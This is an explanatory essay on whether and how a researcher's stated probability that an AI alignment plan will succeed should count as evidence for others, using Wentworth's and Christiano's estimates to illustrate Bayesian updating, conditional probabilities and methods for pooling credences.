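# Should a researcher's probability that an alignment plan will succeed count as evidence for others?

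## What is the question, and what can a listener do with the number?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what their makers intend. Researchers disagree about which approach could achieve this. Some publish an alignment plan, which proposes a course of research or engineering toward that goal, and a few state a probability that the plan will succeed. Philosophers and people in the field have both written about how others should treat such a probability, which is a question about expert opinion in general.

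A well-known example is *The Plan* (2021), in which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out his research priorities as a series of questions and answers. He planned to clear up what he called fundamental confusions about agency (what it means for a bacterium, a market or a neural network to have goals and a picture of the world) and then build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. All of this had to happen before artificial general intelligence arrived, because Wentworth expected it to kill everyone if nobody had solved the problem by then. His imaginary questioner called the plan awfully optimistic and asked whether he thought it was viable. Wentworth answered, "Better than a 50/50 chance of working in time."

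Some readers take the alignment problem seriously but cannot judge research on the theory of agency. Before opening the post, such a reader would have given any one plan perhaps a one in ten chance of success. A researcher who has spent years on the subject puts the chance for his own plan above one in two. Should the reader revise that estimate, and by how much?

Checking the reasons is harder here than with most expert opinions. Wentworth expected the field to move, within about five years, from a stage where nobody knows which questions to ask to one with a roadmap and a set of tools. He based that timeline on the current rate of progress and a gut feeling. One route he had in mind involved abstraction, the way a mind or a trained network condenses many details into "tree" or "car". He hoped for an instrument that would measure abstractions as a thermometer measures temperature, but said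 he didn't expect others to find this route plausible yet.

Few people are in a position to check, either. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on the subject. People who follow the work disagree about it. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth described his main mathematical result as a major foothold on the problem. A commenter who had read the early posts on that result replied that it did not look like much progress. Wentworth had lowered his own estimate by then.

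Wentworth's deadline was the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Many writers prefer the term transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, because it is defined by the technology's effects rather than by how it works. On either definition, a plan that works only a year after the deadline counts as a failure.

### Credence, odds and updating

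Wentworth's number is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. When exactly one of several possibilities must be true, a person's credences in them should add up to 1, so someone who gives a plan a 0.2 chance of success should give it a 0.8 chance of failure.

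Odds express the same belief as the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Odds make it easier to calculate how evidence changes a belief. Evidence here means any observation that is more or less likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a driver hears a hum from one wheel and thinks there is a 20% chance that the bearing has failed. A mechanic test-drives the car and blames the bearing. How much the driver's credence should change depends on how often the mechanic blames the bearing when it is at fault and when it isn't. Suppose the mechanic blames it in 90% of cars with a bad bearing, and in 30% of cars with some other fault, since worn tyres make a similar noise. Out of 100 humming cars, 20 have a bad bearing, and the mechanic blames it in 18 of them. The other 80 have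 some other fault, and the mechanic blames the bearing in 24. The bearing is therefore bad in 18 of the 42 cars where the mechanic blames it, so the driver's credence should rise from 20% to about 43%.

The calculation is quicker with odds. The verdict is three times as likely if the bearing is bad (90%) as if it is sound (30%). Multiplying the initial odds that the bearing is bad, 1 to 4, by this factor, called the likelihood ratio, gives 3 to 4, which is 43% again. Revising a belief this way is called Bayesian updating. The figures come from Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, where they describe a medical test.

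The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio. A mechanic who blames the bearing in 60% of the bad cases and 20% of the others provides evidence exactly as strong as the first mechanic's. If the first mechanic had cleared the bearing, the ratio would have been 10 to 70, and the driver's credence would have dropped to about 3%. A mechanic who blames the bearing in every car provides no evidence, however sure he sounds, because the ratio is 1.

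The driver in this story had to judge the mechanic but didn't need to understand bearings. The example is hopeful for a reader of *The Plan* who can't assess the technical work. But the driver can check the mechanic's past repairs, and the reader has no similar track record to check because no alignment plan has yet met its deadline.

### Adopting the number, weighing it, or setting it aside

The reader could adopt Wentworth's credence, as many patients adopt a surgeon's estimate of the risk of an operation. Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, illustrates when this makes sense. If your brain is a sundial and the expert's is an atomic clock, then once you have the clock's reading, the sundial adds effectively no information, and you should not average the two. But Lewis's wider argument concerns the balance of opinion among everyone at least as well placed as oneself,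 and one researcher's confidence in his own plan is much weaker evidence than a consensus.

Or the reader could weigh the number as the driver weighed the verdict, by asking how much more likely a researcher in Wentworth's position would be to say "better than 50/50" if the plan were going to work than if it were not. It might be much more likely or hardly more likely, and the reader would raise their own probability accordingly.

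The remaining option is to set the number aside and look at the reasons. A reader who does this starts from the arguments and the facts and works out their own account of why the plan would work or fail. People in the field often call this an inside view. *Dangers of deference*, an essay in favour of this option, recommends keeping other people's arguments and information while still thinking "as though thinking matters". The reader would still consider Wentworth's arguments, but would give no weight to the bare fact that they led him to a probability above 50%.

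Setting the number aside and adopting it outright are the extreme cases of weighing it. The reader who began at 10% has odds of 1 to 9. If Wentworth's statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, the reader stays at 10% and has in effect set the number aside. A ratio of 3 moves the reader to 25%, and a ratio of 9 to 50%. So a reader who jumps from 10% to 50% because of the post has treated the statement as nine times as likely to come from a researcher whose plan will succeed as from one whose plan will fail, even if they never thought of it that way. A reader who would adopt the researcher's number whatever it was goes further, and treats their own earlier opinion as containing no information that the researcher's lacks.

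A ratio of 1 can have different causes. Researchers may announce confidence in their plans regardless of the plans' merits, like the mechanic who always blames the bearing. Or the listener may already know everything the number is based on. Rice, in *Epistemic deference*, suggests that deferring to someone requires not knowing the "full story", meaning the reasoning for a position and the reasoning of those who reject it. Anyone who knew all that would be an expert of sorts, and would have little use for another expert's conclusion.

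A listener may also have a reason to set the number aside even if it is informative. Owen Cotton-Barratt points out in *Deferring* (2022) that people who act on their own models test them against the world and so improve them faster. A student might therefore accept Wentworth's credence as good evidence and still choose to work without it for a while.

Deference means letting another person's credence replace or strongly shape one's own because of who holds it, and adoption is its plainest form. If the mechanic jacks up the car and lets the driver feel the wheel wobble, the driver is hardly deferring, because the belief in a bad bearing now rests mainly on the wobble. Deference also comes in degrees. Cotton-Barratt describes a person choosing between two jobs, whose friends and family all favour the one that person thinks is worse. Their opinion might change the person's choice if it was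 close, but not if the person clearly preferred the other job.

Cotton-Barratt distinguishes deferring to someone who knows better from deferring to authority, which means going along with a view because a boss, a client or the law requires it. The two are easy to confuse inside a research group. A junior researcher can carry out a director's plan well for years without sharing the director's belief that it will work.

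Cotton-Barratt recommends that people defer when they are at an early stage of learning a field that has something like agreed measures of progress. He says he is less sure what to advise in fields without such measures. In 2021, Wentworth described alignment as a field that lacked them.

### Holding two credences at once

A person who takes other people's opinions into account ends up with two probabilities for the same claim. Their independent impression is the credence they would have from their own model alone, and their overall credence is the one they hold after also counting what others believe. According to *Independent impression*, a reference entry on the discussion site EA Forum, a blog commenter named Rolf Nelson complained in 2008 that there was no accepted word for a person's opinion before they factor in the opinions of others, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk,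 proposed "independent impression". Lewis later wrote of credence "by my lights" and credence "all things considered".

Katja Grace (2017) gives an everyday example in *Impression track records*. A friend describes a project she has just begun, and it seems to you a foolish idea with no chance. Then you find that other friends, who have experience with similar projects, are enthusiastic about it. You may well conclude that she will probably succeed, even though the idea still seems just as bad to you and you understand its design no better. You changed your estimate because you learned how the project looks to people who are better placed to judge it.

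Suppose a reader of *The Plan* gives it only a 5% chance of success because its steps seem too vague, then moves to 15% after hearing that several people with the relevant mathematical background think the approach is promising. The two figures are consistent because they rest on different evidence. The 5% reflects only the arguments the reader has followed, while the 15% also takes into account that these people were impressed.

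Impressions and beliefs are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Robin Hanson, an economist who took part in the early discussion, asked whether something he had recently looked up in an encyclopedia counted as his impression or his belief. Nearly everything in a person's own model comes from other people. The reader who finds the plan vague, for example, learned from someone what a precise research plan looks like. Still, the reader can roughly separate the two for a particular claim by asking what they would think of this plan if they hadn't heard anyone else's view of its chances.

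It helps when speakers say whether they are giving their impression or their overall credence. Otherwise, a listener can count the same opinion twice, once from the person who formed it and again from someone who merely adopted it. Lewis holds that the impression is usually more useful to publish, because others can combine it with impressions from elsewhere, and that the overall credence is mainly for private use. In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Claire Zabel wrote that she rarely saw anyone try to make this distinction outside the rationalist and effective altruism communities, two overlapping movements concerned with clear reasoning and with doing the most good.

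### Who has to decide

Some readers of a post like Wentworth's are only curious and can leave the matter open. Others have to act.

A funder must choose among plans, several of which may have confident authors. Charity donors often handle a similar problem by relying on specialists. *Deference Culture in EA* notes that many people in effective altruism came to it through GiveWell, which employs a full-time team to evaluate charities because the work is hard. A funder of alignment research can hire advisers too, but must then decide how far to trust them. The advisers would be judging the same probability, with the same shortage of finished plans to compare it with.

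Someone choosing a research career commits years instead of money. *Deference Culture in EA* reports frequent conversations with highly involved people who still defer to others on such choices without looking into them. A high probability of success gives this person a reason to join the plan, since the work would probably not be wasted, but also a reason to go elsewhere, since the plan may well succeed without their help.

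A government official has to decide how far to rely on technical solutions rather than on limits on what developers may build or release. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out research priorities by policy area, including ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. The *International AI safety report 2026* gathers scientific evidence for policymakers but makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's page on the report. An official who has read both must still form a view on whether the research will produce those solutions in time.

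The same probability can support different decisions by different listeners. A 10% chance of solving alignment could easily justify a grant, but an official who gave up other safeguards because of it would be accepting a 90% chance that the plan would fail. Even Wentworth's figure, taken at face value, is compatible with a nearly even chance that the plan fails or comes too late.

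## What does a probability that a plan succeeds refer to?

In *The Plan*, Wentworth gave his plan better than even odds of "working in time", but the steps he listed just before that can be read in several ways. After the steps on agency and human values, the third step is only an ellipsis and the fourth is "profit!", an old joke about business plans that leave out a crucial step. A reader can't tell whether the probability includes what the missing step would require, such as the companies that build the most capable AI agreeing to use the method.

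It is also unclear what counts as the plan. Wentworth wrote that if the deadline were only about two years away, he would "slap something together" from whatever he understood by then. If that makeshift system were safe, people would disagree about whether the plan had worked or he had abandoned it. He added that his probability came partly from the chance that variations on the research routes he had described, or quite different ones, might reach the same goal. So a listener who finds a fatal flaw in his work on abstraction has less reason to doubt his probability than it may seem.

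### The parts of success

For an alignment plan to bring about a good outcome, its technique has to produce AI that pursues what its makers intend, and it has to be ready before transformative AI arrives. A developer who uses the technique has to be able to keep up with one who doesn't. The leading developers have to use it, and that has to be enough for things to go well.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, compares alignment to car safety. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he points out that nobody can build a safe car without spending money on seat belts and airbags. Alignment may require money, computing power or time, and a developer in a race may be unwilling to spend any of them.

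People also disagree about what it means for a technique to work. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its makers want, even if it makes mistakes, for example in building a nuclear reactor. He said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism, uses the word for an AI that produces good outcomes when someone runs it. MIRI may also see preventing a safe AI from later building an unsafe one as part of the problem, whereas Christiano leaves that to the safe AI. A 50% chance of "solving alignment" is therefore a much stronger claim in MIRI's sense than in his.

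Some disagreement remains even when both sides mean the same thing. Christiano gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the problem completely on paper in advance, and he thought MIRI would put that chance close to zero.

Suppose a researcher gives a plan a 50% chance, meaning only that the technique will work at all. The other percentages in this table are invented, but none is especially pessimistic.

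| Part | Chance, if everything above it has gone right | Chance that everything so far goes right |
|---|---|---|
| The technique works at all | 50% | 50% |
| It is ready before transformative AI | 50% | 25% |
| It is cheap enough to use | 60% | 15% |
| The leading developers use it | 70% | 10.5% |
| Their using it leads to a good outcome | 80% | 8.4% |

The researcher's 50% corresponds to about 8% for the whole plan. A reader who had given the whole plan 10% would therefore be slightly more optimistic than the researcher, although 10% and 50% look like a sharp disagreement. If the researcher had meant that the technique would work and be ready in time, the same 50% would imply about 17% for the whole plan.

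Each percentage in the middle column is a conditional probability, the chance that one part goes right assuming the parts above it have. Estimating each part separately and multiplying the results is a mistake, because whatever makes one part go well often helps the others too.

To see how large the error can be, suppose alignment is either easy or hard, with equal probability. If it is easy, each of the five parts has a 90% chance of going right, and if it is hard, each has a 10% chance. A researcher who doesn't know which is the case should give any one part a 50% chance. Multiplying those five figures gives about 3%. But all five parts go right about 59% of the time if alignment is easy and almost never if it is hard, so the chance that the whole plan succeeds is about 30%. Multiplying the separate estimates leaves out what each success reveals about how hard alignment is. Once the technique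 has worked, alignment is probably easy, and the chance that the next part goes right is 82% instead of 50%.

Assuming independence has the opposite effect, making success look too likely, when any one of several safeguards would be enough. Christiano told AI Impacts that he was fairly optimistic partly because of such safeguards, which he called "saving throws". There might be no serious problem, or people might cope with it by trial and error, or they might refuse to build AI that would destroy what they value. With five safeguards and the same percentages as before, a person who treated them as independent would put the chance that they all fail at 3%, when it is really 30%. Christiano recognised that the safeguards are correlated, remarking that an incompetent society is more likely both to leave the problem unsolved and to fail to coordinate. He thought this was partly offset because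 strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

The chance that one plan succeeds is also different from the chance that the world does well. The world might do well even if the plan fails, because another plan might work or governments might require developers to use a technique that is too expensive for them to choose in a race. In the second case, the plan would have failed at the "cheap enough" row of the table.

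### An exchange about iterated amplification

A discussion under Paul Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019) shows how hard it can be to establish what a number means, even when the person who gave it takes part. The post concerns iterated amplification, Christiano's scheme for training AI by repeatedly combining and distilling weaker systems. He compares it to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go. AlphaGo Zero makes quick estimates of which moves are good and uses them to guide a slower search through possible continuations. Training then improves these estimates by fitting them to the moves the search chooses, which makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

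In Christiano's scheme, a weak system takes the place of the quick sense. The amplification step runs it many times to produce a better judgment than it could reach in one run, for instance by breaking a question into pieces and answering each one. The distillation step trains the system to reach such judgments directly. If neither step changes what the system is trying to do, the result could be an AI that is both very capable and aligned.

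Ofer, a commenter, thought that distillation would be the hardest step to make safe, and doubted that a system trained under safety restrictions could compete with systems that other developers trained without them. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, replied that Christiano had called the available approaches very difficult but had seen no convincing deal-breakers. Ofer then quoted a more definite statement from 2017, in which Christiano wrote that there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy could eventually be used to train benign, state-of-the-art agents by model-free reinforcement learning.

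That sentence covers only part of what success requires. "Benign" and "state-of-the-art" mean that the technique works and that the result can compete. "Eventually" sets no deadline, and developers may not use a strategy even if they can. Model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without building an explicit picture of its surroundings, is also only one way to make AI. A listener who took 50% as the chance that iterated amplification would prevent a catastrophe would be assuming a great deal that the sentence doesn't state.

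Wei Dai asked Ofer how far behind the aligned systems would be. Ofer gave estimates relative to the time OpenAI would need to build artificial general intelligence as fast as it could. Ofer thought OpenAI had a 0.1% chance of being able to build an aligned version by iterated amplification in the same time, a 3% chance with 10% more time, 5% with twice the time, 30% with ten times and 60% with a hundred times. Ofer's probability for the same plan was therefore 3% or 60% depending on how much delay was acceptable. Ofer had also defined the plan narrowly, warning that a broad enough definition of iterated amplification would include putting alignment researchers in a room with a whiteboard to think of new approaches.

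Wei Dai shared Ofer's suspicion that a developer who aims at both safety and efficiency will get less efficiency than one who aims at efficiency alone. But Christiano seemed more optimistic, and his intuitions came from a more detailed picture of the problem. Wei Dai wrote that this "makes me wonder if I should defer to them", meaning Christiano and others like him. If deferring would be a mistake, Wei Dai thought, policymakers would have to make costly preparations while some of the field's own researchers were telling them that things would probably be all right, and conclusive evidence might come too late. Slow progress on a safety approach would not be conclusive, because the approach might be wrong or the researchers might have started too early.

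Ofer knew of no safety researcher who was extremely optimistic about making aligned AI that could compete. Wei Dai pointed to three published estimates of AI risk that all seemed too optimistic. Ofer replied that those estimates probably already allowed for governments stepping in, so they gave little reason to think that governments weren't needed. Christiano then wrote that he normally put the probability that "we'd be fine without any kind of coordination" at about 50%.

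Wei Dai asked Christiano what the number meant. Did "without coordination" apply until artificial general intelligence arrived, or until the end of the universe? Did the 50% cover every threat to humanity's future, only those from AI, or only failures of alignment in the narrow sense? Would humanity be "fine" if it merely survived, or only if the future turned out nearly as good as it could be? Wei Dai also asked whether Christiano had a document explaining all his estimates. Christiano did not answer in the thread.

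Even with answers to all those questions, Wei Dai could not have learned much from the 50% about whether to defer to Christiano on amplification. People could be fine without coordination because amplification works, because the problem turns out not to exist, or because ordinary trial and error solves it. Christiano told AI Impacts that he gave all of these a reasonable chance.

### Conditional on what?

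Ofer's objection about the three estimates rests on the difference between conditional and unconditional probabilities. An unconditional estimate accounts for everything that might happen, including government action, while a conditional one assumes something, such as that governments do nothing. Ofer suggested asking researchers how likely it was that competitive, aligned AI would exist in ten years if governments did not intervene.

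Confusing a conditional probability with an unconditional one can badly mislead an official. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that things will go well if governments coordinate, a 50% chance if they don't, and a 60% chance that they will coordinate. The researcher's unconditional estimate is then 74%. An official who hears 74% may decide that coordination isn't worth the effort. But that estimate already includes the 60% chance that governments coordinate, and if they don't, the researcher's estimate is only 50%.

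The probability that a plan succeeds can depend more on the conditions assumed than on the plan itself. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of AI takeover under five levels of effort. His estimates ranged from 7% with the most political will to 75% with almost no dedicated effort. Neither figure is his overall estimate, which would depend on how likely he considers each level of effort.

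*AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, recommends but does not predict a plan in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and use the time to solve alignment. According to 80,000 Hours, the group gives a 5–20% chance that this plan or something like it happens, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. On these estimates, the plan has a roughly 85% chance of avoiding total catastrophe if governments adopt it, and the chance that they adopt it and avoid total catastrophe is about 4–17%. Either figure could be reported as the plan's chance of success.

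In the same interview, Kokotajlo said that researchers would probably solve alignment given enough time if the world carried out the plan really well. But his "all-things-considered view", which did not assume that the plan would go ahead, was that they would not solve it in time. Gregory Lewis used almost the same phrase for a credence that takes other people's opinions into account, so a listener has to work out which meaning the speaker intends.

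### Whose opinions the number already includes

A researcher's number may be an independent impression or an overall credence, and a listener should treat the two differently. Suppose a researcher's independent impression, based on her own model, is that a plan has a 70% chance of success, while well-informed colleagues put it at 20%. She trusts their judgment as much as her own, so she averages the two figures and publishes 45% as her overall credence.

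A listener mistakes the 45% for her independent impression. He knows that her colleagues are sceptical, so he averages it with their 20% and gets about 33%. But she had already adjusted for their scepticism, so their opinion now has three times the weight of hers, although he meant to weigh them equally. The same double adjustment occurs with any other method of combining opinions that moves the listener toward the colleagues.

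The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the researcher publishes a 70% that doesn't account for her colleagues' views, and the listener assumes it does, the listener's estimate will leave out the colleagues' doubts.

Christiano didn't say which kind of number his 50% was. Wei Dai thought Christiano's optimism came from Christiano's own detailed intuitions, which would make the 50% closer to an independent impression. Christiano's interview with AI Impacts gives some support for that reading. In it, he explained his optimism mainly by his reaction to the arguments, and said he didn't understand other people's views that well.

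### Numbers that change from day to day

In the AI Impacts interview, Christiano also gave a percentage that sounds like a probability but is an expected loss. He said that alignment was "like 10% doominess" and explained, when asked, that failing to align AI would make the future 10% worse in expectation. A 10% chance of losing everything fits that description, and so does a 20% chance of losing half. He used the quantity to estimate the value of research. If a large effort could cut the loss from 10% to 5%, and one more person contributed a thousandth of that effort, that person would save about 1/20,000 of the future's value.

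The 10% is consistent with his LessWrong comment, in which he gave a 50% chance of being fine without coordination. The 10% was an expected loss, covered only AI that wasn't trying to do what its makers wanted, and wasn't conditional on coordination failing. He also said the loss would be more than 10% if AI came soon, so this figure also depended on when AI arrived.

Christiano warned his interviewers that all his numbers were "very made up" and that he would give different ones if they asked again. He said his views changed as he learned more, but that their inconsistency from day to day was large compared with those changes. He suspected that other people's views were even less coherent than his.

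This limits what a listener can learn from small differences. If a researcher's answers vary between 40% and 60%, then whether they say "better than 50/50" may depend mostly on the day someone asked. A drop from 50% to 40% between two interviews may not reflect any new evidence. But the listener can still distinguish this researcher from one whose answers vary between 2% and 10%. Day-to-day noise brings the likelihood ratio for a fine distinction close to 1, but may leave the ratio for a coarse one well above 1.

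Asking a researcher several times and averaging the answers would help if they worked out each answer without relying on earlier ones. Christiano admitted that he sometimes anchors on numbers he has given before, and joked that if someone reminded him that he had once said 85%, he would say it was probably 82%. A researcher who repeats the same figure for years may therefore have a stable opinion, or may just be remembering an earlier answer.

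The 2017 statement about amplification is a good argument for researchers giving even a made-up number instead of only words. Christiano called 50% "a very good chance", and many readers who saw only those words would have guessed something much higher. Comparisons may also be steadier than the figures. Christiano called his 10% "kind of a random number", but he was confident that it was lower than anyone at MIRI would give and higher than almost everyone else in the world would.

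### Questions for the researcher

A listener who has the chance to ask could clear up most of this with a few questions:

- What would have to happen, and by when, for you to say that the plan had succeeded?
- Does your number include the chance that developers can afford the technique and choose to use it?
- What are you assuming that governments and other researchers will do, and what would the number be if they did nothing?
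- Is it the probability of an outcome, or an estimate of how much value would be lost on average?
- Is it your own impression, or have you already adjusted it toward people who disagree with you?
- How different might your answer have been last week?

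## How does a stated probability count as evidence?

Even once the researcher has answered all of these questions and the listener knows exactly what her 50% refers to, he still has to decide how much it should change his own credence. Decision analysts, who study how to choose well under uncertainty, have worked on this problem since the 1970s. Their standard method is to treat a stated probability the same way as the mechanic's verdict on the wheel bearing.

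*Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) traces the idea to P. A. Morris, who wrote in 1974 that consulting an expert is like performing an experiment. The listener doesn't know the result in advance, and some results are more likely if the claim is true. Morris later pointed out that the number means different things to the two people. The researcher's 50% summarises what she knows, while the listener learns that somebody with her training, sources and hopes for the plan said 50%.

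To work out how much he learns, the listener needs two probabilities, and Valsecchi describes a thought experiment for finding them. If an honest clairvoyant told the listener that the plan will work, how likely would he think it that the researcher says 50%? Call this probability a. Let b be the probability he would give if the clairvoyant told him that the plan will fail. If his credence before hearing the researcher was p, Bayes' theorem gives

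new credence = a × p / (a × p + b × (1 − p))

or, in odds,

new odds = old odds × a / b.

The likelihood ratio, a/b, can be far from 1 only if the listener thinks the researcher's judgment is strongly correlated with whether the plan will succeed.

### One number, four answers

Suppose a researcher and a listener both start by giving a plan a 10% chance, because they agree that about one in ten plans of this kind succeeds. The listener studies the plan for a few weeks and moves to 20%. The researcher has studied it for years and says 50%.

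Suppose also that she is calibrated, meaning that the claims she gives 50% come true half the time. Imagine 200 such plans, of which 20 will work and 180 will fail. She gives 50% to 18 of them, so 9 of those work and 9 fail. She has therefore given 50% to 9 of the 20 plans that will work (45%) and 9 of the 180 that will fail (5%), which makes the likelihood ratio 9.

Working from the change in each person's odds gives the same figure more quickly. The researcher's odds started at 1 to 9 and are now 1 to 1, so her evidence multiplied them by 9. The listener's odds also started at 1 to 9 and rose to 1 to 4, so his own study multiplied them by 2.25.

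The listener's new credence depends on how he thinks her number came about.

| What the listener believes about her 50% | Factor applied to his odds of 1/4 | New odds | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It comes from evidence independent of his | 9 | 9/4 | 69% |
| It already takes all his evidence into account | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| It is weaker evidence than it appears | 3 | 3/4 | 43% |
| She would have said it whatever the plan's prospects | 1 | 1/4 | 20% |

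Independence here means that, once we know whether the plan will work, what the listener found gives no further clue to what the researcher found. The listener then ends up more confident than either of them was before, because each had found separate reasons to think better of the plan than they did at first.

The 50% answer applies if, for example, the listener studied the plan only by reading the researcher's own posts. His factor of 2.25 is then already part of her factor of 9, so multiplying by the full 9 would count it twice. Only the remaining factor of 4 (9 divided by 2.25) is new to him. This may be common in alignment, where a few people often write most of what there is to read about a plan. In the extreme case, an expert who merely repeats the listener's opinions back to him, whom Valsecchi calls "the ultimate yes-man", gives him no reason to change his mind.

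The third row uses a factor of 3 for a listener who thinks the researcher knows something but is less reliable than a calibrated expert. How much the listener should discount the researcher's probability depends on how well researchers forecast.

The same 50% has therefore led to conclusions from 20% to 69%, and other cases could fall outside that range. When two people have some evidence in common, the listener can multiply the two people's odds together, then divide by the odds that the shared evidence alone would support. Suppose both of them read about an encouraging experiment that would justify odds of 1 to 2. The listener then found a flaw in the plan and went down to 20% (odds of 1 to 4), while the researcher found further support and went up to 50% (odds of 1 to 1). Their combined odds are 1/4 × 1 ÷ 1/2, which is 1/2, or 33%.

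A stated 50% can lower a listener's probability even when his own is already below 50%. Suppose the researcher had earlier given the plan 67%, or odds of 2:1, and had shared all her evidence with the listener. He then found a serious problem with the plan on his own, which left him at 20%. If she now says 50%, she must have learned something that halved her odds. Provided it isn't the same problem, he should also halve his odds, from 1:4 to 1:8, which puts him at 11%.

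All these answers also depend on the researcher's starting probability of 10%. If she had begun at 30%, evidence that took her to 50% would have multiplied her odds by only 7/3, and a listener with independent evidence would end at 37% instead of 69%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) recommends dividing out the other person's starting credence when it is known. The paper notes that people often reveal it by saying that they used to think one thing and now think another. A listener who doesn't know her starting point can still combine his odds with hers, but he then takes on her initial opinion along with her evidence. He may want to do this if he respects her judgment as well as her information.

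### Multiplying odds

A listener who has just met a researcher can hardly estimate a and b, and the full calculation would be enormous. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) calculate that a person with opinions on two claims, who meets two others with credences in steps of 10%, would need to consider more than 300,000 possibilities. They offer a shortcut called Upco ("updating on the credences of others"), in which the listener multiplies his odds by the other person's.

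The rule gives the same result as Bayes' theorem if the listener assumes that the other person's chance of stating a given number is proportional to that number if the claim is true, and to one minus that number if it is false. If she rounds to the nearest 10%, she says 90% with a probability of 9/55 when the claim is true and 1/55 when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 9, which is also the odds that 90% expresses. The likelihood ratio equals her stated odds for every other number she might say, too.

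Easwaran and colleagues trace the formula to an 1857 article by George Boole on testimony. Morris derived a multiplicative rule for calibrated experts in *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977).

Under this rule, people who agree can make each other more confident. Easwaran and colleagues take an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor works out a drug dose and is 97% confident in it. An equally qualified colleague, working independently, reaches the same dose with 96% confidence. Averaging would slightly lower the first doctor's confidence, even though the colleague has confirmed the result. Multiplying the doctors' odds, about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, gives about 776 to 1, or 99.9%. Each doctor had allowed a few percent for the chance of a mistake, but two separate mistakes would be unlikely to lead to the same dose.

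But in the running example, Upco leaves the listener at 20%, because a stated 50% has odds of 1 to 1 and multiplying his odds by 1 changes nothing. This is awkward because he would also stay at 20% if the researcher's number were pure noise, and she may have years of evidence behind it.

The trouble comes from assuming that someone with no evidence would say 50%. That makes sense for a question like whether Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay or Paraguay, but not for a research plan that both people would give 10% before looking into it. Easwaran and colleagues call the probability that carries no information the break-even point, and they let the listener move it from 50%. In their example, a group of friends is planning a beach day in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time. If three of them each say 80% without having seen a forecast, plain multiplication gives over 98%.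 With the break-even point at 80%, they stay at 80%, which is right because nobody has learned anything about that day.

The listener can move the break-even point by dividing the stated odds by the break-even odds before multiplying by his own odds. A break-even point at the shared 10% gives a factor of 9 and a credence of 69%. One at his own 20% gives a factor of 4 and a credence of 50%. In that second case he would adopt whatever number the researcher gave, which amounts to deferring to her completely as an expert.

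The choice of break-even point can determine whether people raise or lower their probabilities. Suppose two listeners have studied the plan separately and both give it 20%. If the break-even point is 10%, each has found evidence in favour, and both should go up to 36% after comparing notes. Under plain Upco, the break-even point is 50%, so each 20% counts as evidence against the plan and both listeners would go down to 6%.

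A listener can also adjust the break-even point to allow for optimism. Easwaran and colleagues imagine a basketball fan who tends to overrate the home team, so that a 60% from this fan is no evidence either way for a home win. If the researcher were equally optimistic about her own plans, and the listener set her break-even point at 60%, hearing 50% from her would lower his probability from 20% to 14%.

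The listener can also give the researcher a weight and raise her factor to that power. A weight of 1/2 takes the square root of her factor, turning 9 into 3 and producing the 43% in the table. Moving her break-even point from 10% to 25% also gives a factor of 3, but the two adjustments reflect different suspicions and would give different results if she had said 10%. A listener who thinks her evidence is only half as strong as it looks would stay at 20%. A listener who thinks she is a hopeful person whose neutral answer is 25% would take 10% as a bad sign and drop to 8%. So a listener who doesn't fully trust her numbers also needs some idea of what is wrong with them.

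### Averaging and multiplying compared

Many people would average 20% and 50%. Others prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to multiplying the two odds and taking the square root.

| Method | Result for 20% and 50% |
|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 35% |
| Average the log-odds | 33% |
| Multiply the odds | 20% |
| Multiply the odds, with a shared starting point of 10% | 69% |

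The two averages are similar here, but they have different justifications. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, found conditions under which averaging probabilities agrees with Bayes' theorem. They considered a listener who has decided what number he expects the expert to state on average, but not how likely she is to state each possible number. His new credence is then his old one plus some fraction of the difference between what he heard and what he expected. If his credence is 20%, the researcher says 50%, and the fraction is one half, the result depends on what he expected her to say. If he expected 20%, he moves to 35%, the simple average. If he expected anyone who publishes a plan to say 50%, he stays at 20%, and if he expected 60%, he drops to 15%. Taking the simple average therefore assumes that he expected her, on average, to agree with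 him.

Another drawback of averaging probabilities is that the result can depend on the order in which a person meets others. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, someone at 30% who averages first with a person at 50% and then with one at 80% ends at 60%. In the opposite order, they end at 52.5%. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, show that Upco is the only standard rule that avoids this problem when the new opinion also changes the person's other beliefs.

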